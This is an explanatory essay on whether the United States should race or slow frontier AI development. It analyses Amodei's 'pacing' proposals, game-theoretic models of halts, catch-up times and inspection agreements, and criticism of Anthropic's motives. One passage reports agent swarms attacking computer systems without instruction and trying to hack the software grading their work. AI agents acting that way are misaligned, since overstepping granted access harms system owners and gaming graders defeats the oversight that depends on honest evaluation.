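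American officials have often treated the race as a reason not to slow down. Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson fear that such talk creates the race it describes, because each country takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same point using the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that a country cannot treat its opponent's choice as fixed because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

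Chips are the clearest case so far of American pressure provoking a Chinese effort. Chan says American restrictions kicked China's long-standing work on its own chips "into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%. Restrictions that cut off supply leave Chinese companies no choice but to find a substitute. A faster American laboratory may not provoke the same effort, because it gives them something new to copy and they may be content to do so.

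The decision rule can account for such reactions. With v and h at 10, both lags at three months and K at 50, the United States ended up at −20 by racing and −30 by following. If racing provoked China into copying in two months instead of three, racing would also come to −30. If, in addition, China had only an even chance of going first when the United States held back, following would average −15 and be clearly better. The case for racing therefore depends on the rival pressing ahead even when unprovoked.

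## Can a leader slow down without losing its lead?

A leader can also slow down and stay in front, using part of its lead for safety and defence. A country that is six months ahead could take two months to test its models and secure its laboratories, and still be four months ahead of its rival. Whether it can do this without being overtaken depends on how long its lead is and what the rival does in the meantime.

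### Amodei's case for pacing

In the best-known proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He uses "pacing" to mean slowing down without halting.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions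 of dollars of damage.

People proposed a slowdown as early as 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI behave as intended, before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

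His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls on China in the meantime.

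The idea had support inside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement on pacing from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies and report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed Amodei's call.

### The speed limit and the training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one used only internally.

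The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing it, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Researchers could still use the previous model, so improvements would still compound, but less strongly. If a new generation normally took four months, a three-month wait would leave researchers only one month with the newest model.

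Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

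*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is longer than most of the measured lags.

Anthropic's CEO has a commercial interest in this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic is also slowing down from a fast pace, since METR had found weeks earlier that it was progressing about twice as fast as before.

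### How long can a leader halt?

If a rival makes all its progress on its own, a leader that is L months ahead can halt for L months before the rival catches up. If the rival makes part of its progress by copying the leader, catching up takes longer than L months, because the rival has less left to copy as it gets closer.

Suppose the rival is six months behind and keeping pace, with half its speed coming from its own research and half from copying. Each month, the rival at first gains half a month of the leader's normal progress from its own work and another half from copying. Copying therefore covers a twelfth of the remaining six-month gap each month.

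| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Rival's progress per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| 8.3 | 0 | 0.50 |

The leader can halt for 8.3 months instead of six. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the general formula. If u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts, then

catch-up time = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

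With equal shares, u is 1 and the catch-up time is 1.39 times the lead. A leader three months ahead could halt for just over four months before being caught, and one seven months ahead in cyber capability could halt for almost ten.

The extra time depends on copying getting harder as the gap closes. A leader that halted would have only six months before its rival drew level if the rival could copy at full speed throughout, and twelve if the leader cut off all copying on the day it halted. The leader may have only days if the rival can steal its weights.

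Under the decision rule, a leader loses v for each month of its lead that it gives up. If v is 10, giving up two months means a loss of 20. The delay is worthwhile if the safety work cuts the chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000 from 5% to 2%, since the expected loss falls by 30. If the leader waits so long that the rival overtakes it, the loss from waiting jumps, because the country then also suffers the monthly loss h and perhaps the fixed loss F.

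### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows without stopping can keep its lead much longer. Gan shows that the rival never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the rival's own research. In the example, the rival's own research moves at half the leader's normal speed.

At three-quarters speed, the leader's gap over the rival shrinks from six towards three and then levels off. The leader stays ahead because slowing down also gives the rival less to copy. After four years it is a year behind its original schedule, which gives it the extra year Amodei wants. But with a gap of three, it could halt for only 4.9 months in an emergency, instead of 8.3.

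A leader can slow down without losing its lead only if its rival does not speed up its own research. If China responded to the slowdown by doubling its research speed, it would overtake the leader in just over 13 months.

### A pause that both countries join

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is mainly interested in an agreement under which both countries stop. His scenario runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up research. Using a powerful model or training a stronger one can cause a catastrophe, but safety research reduces both dangers.

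Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halts. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by copying. Gan then uses the model to calculate how the catch-up time changes during a pause.

Even if both countries stop their capability research, they keep adding chips. The later a follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating immediately, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two, although the visible gap in capability is the same in each case.

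Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pay for inspections. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if inspectors do not catch it in time. If they catch it, the other country restarts and both get 1. A 32% chance of catching the cheating in time is enough to remove the temptation, because cheating is then worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

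As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to find the same violation, so inspections have to become more intensive and more expensive.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of sufficient inspections | Value of the pause after paying | Better than racing (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
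| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, but if they cost twice as much, it never starts. If both countries also promise to do the same safety research, and inspectors check that they do, it lasts 25.5 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement could not start at the original inspection cost. The AI Futures Project's own plan involves a five-year pause, far longer than any of these agreements would last.

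Some of Gan's results count against Amodei's speed limit. Gan models a rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, which is close to a waiting period. For the leader alone, the rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the follower racing, the chance that either country causes one rises from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most when its models are already very powerful, which lets the follower catch up, so that two projects are dangerous at once. Spreading the slowdown over the whole period works much better. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout, instead of 50% and 5%, the risk falls to 41%.

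These percentages depend on the optimistic assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Under that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower's project continues after the leader has finished, the risk is 79%.

The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast either. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and he assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In his scenario, even a follower that cheated successfully would not finish first, because it would have nobody left to copy once it was ahead. The shrinking catch-up time therefore matters only if the follower's temporary lead would be dangerous. The case for racing rests on the same fear of a window of vulnerability.

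### Why hidden models make cheating attractive

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can develop at any speed up to a maximum, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it can become more likely as the gap widens. A company paces when it develops only as fast as safety knowledge advances.

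Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's profits by 40% a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 20%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profits grow by an extra 10% a year (half the difference between 40% and 20%). Both will therefore race if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is below 10%. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 20% a year, so it will do so only if the risk is above 20%. If the risk is between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

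The companies can hold each other to a slow pace by threatening to race if the other does. But a company's newest models are usually internal, and its rival sees them only on release. If models are released eight months after they are built, a company that cheats can race unseen for eight months and gain a lead worth four months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but only at the same full speed, so it never makes up those four months.

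The arrangement can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the same example, if companies discount future profits at 25% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a hidden period of about four years when the yearly risk is 15%, about eight months when it is 11%, and none when it is 10%.

One proposed remedy is to embed outside evaluators who can see internal models, which would shorten the hidden period. This is the best argument for starting with Amodei's first step. Anthropic's pause in releases protects the public from misuse but leaves rivals guessing for longer about what the company has. METR's visit only partly solved that problem, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

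The model leaves out copying. If rivals could quickly copy a secret advance once it was released, the cheater's lead would not last and cheating would be less tempting. The model also assumes that companies cannot affect safety progress. If safety knowledge is already far behind, the leader keeps racing even in the version where companies are otherwise willing to pace. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies, though they think it may also apply to the United States and China.

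### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Amodei accepts part of this objection and calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

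According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Gan's scenario suggests that such measures could lengthen the leader's longest possible halt by a few months. Halving the follower's rate of copying extends it from 12 months to 15.2, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5.

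The objection is weak against what Anthropic has done so far. Six weeks is shorter than any recent estimate of the American lead, and other American companies are still moving. The objection is stronger against the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, as he estimates, and half of China's progress comes from copying, the United States could halt for 8 to 17 months without losing its lead. Two years would require either China's agreement or a gradual slowdown that China did not exploit.

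### Should companies set the pace?

Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. When the company called in June for a way to slow or pause AI development, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine. The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

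A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Investors did not seem to mind the November announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

The training delay is also hard to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers to safety work. Both could be right. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason to have outsiders with access to the company confirm the delay, though it does not make his argument wrong.

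A company that slows down alone may also achieve little. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who was leading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). If Anthropic loses six weeks and OpenAI does not, the American frontier is hardly delayed. The United States therefore loses little, but society gains almost no time.

### Is pacing too weak?

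Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much delay each measure would provide. The figures are medians from the model of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and have wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
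| 60-to-90-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He reckons that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, waiting 14 days for each one adds up to 84 days. Even that assumes nothing improves during the waits, which is why his figure is higher than Lifland's. He wants Anthropic to stop on its own and raise the alarm.

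A commenter defending Anthropic on StanislavKrym's post explained why the company might refuse to stop. Suppose AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stops alone, the chance falls by 20 points, unless stopping persuades others to stop or gets governments to act. The disagreement is largely about how likely stopping is to have either effect and whether Anthropic is that much safer than its competitors.

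Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, while Amodei seems to think a much shorter delay could be enough. If Lifland is right, the United States could not plausibly have a long enough lead, so an agreement with China becomes essential.

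### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The main American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. Amodei says the accord also favours steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord addresses companies' care rather than their speed, and Amodei's speed limit is still only a proposal to Congress.

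In September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and encouraged further cooperation. If runaway agents from one country broke into networks in the other, a quick explanation over the hotline might stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack. But the hotline would not let either government check how fast the other's AI labs are advancing, which the agreement Gan describes would require from the first day.
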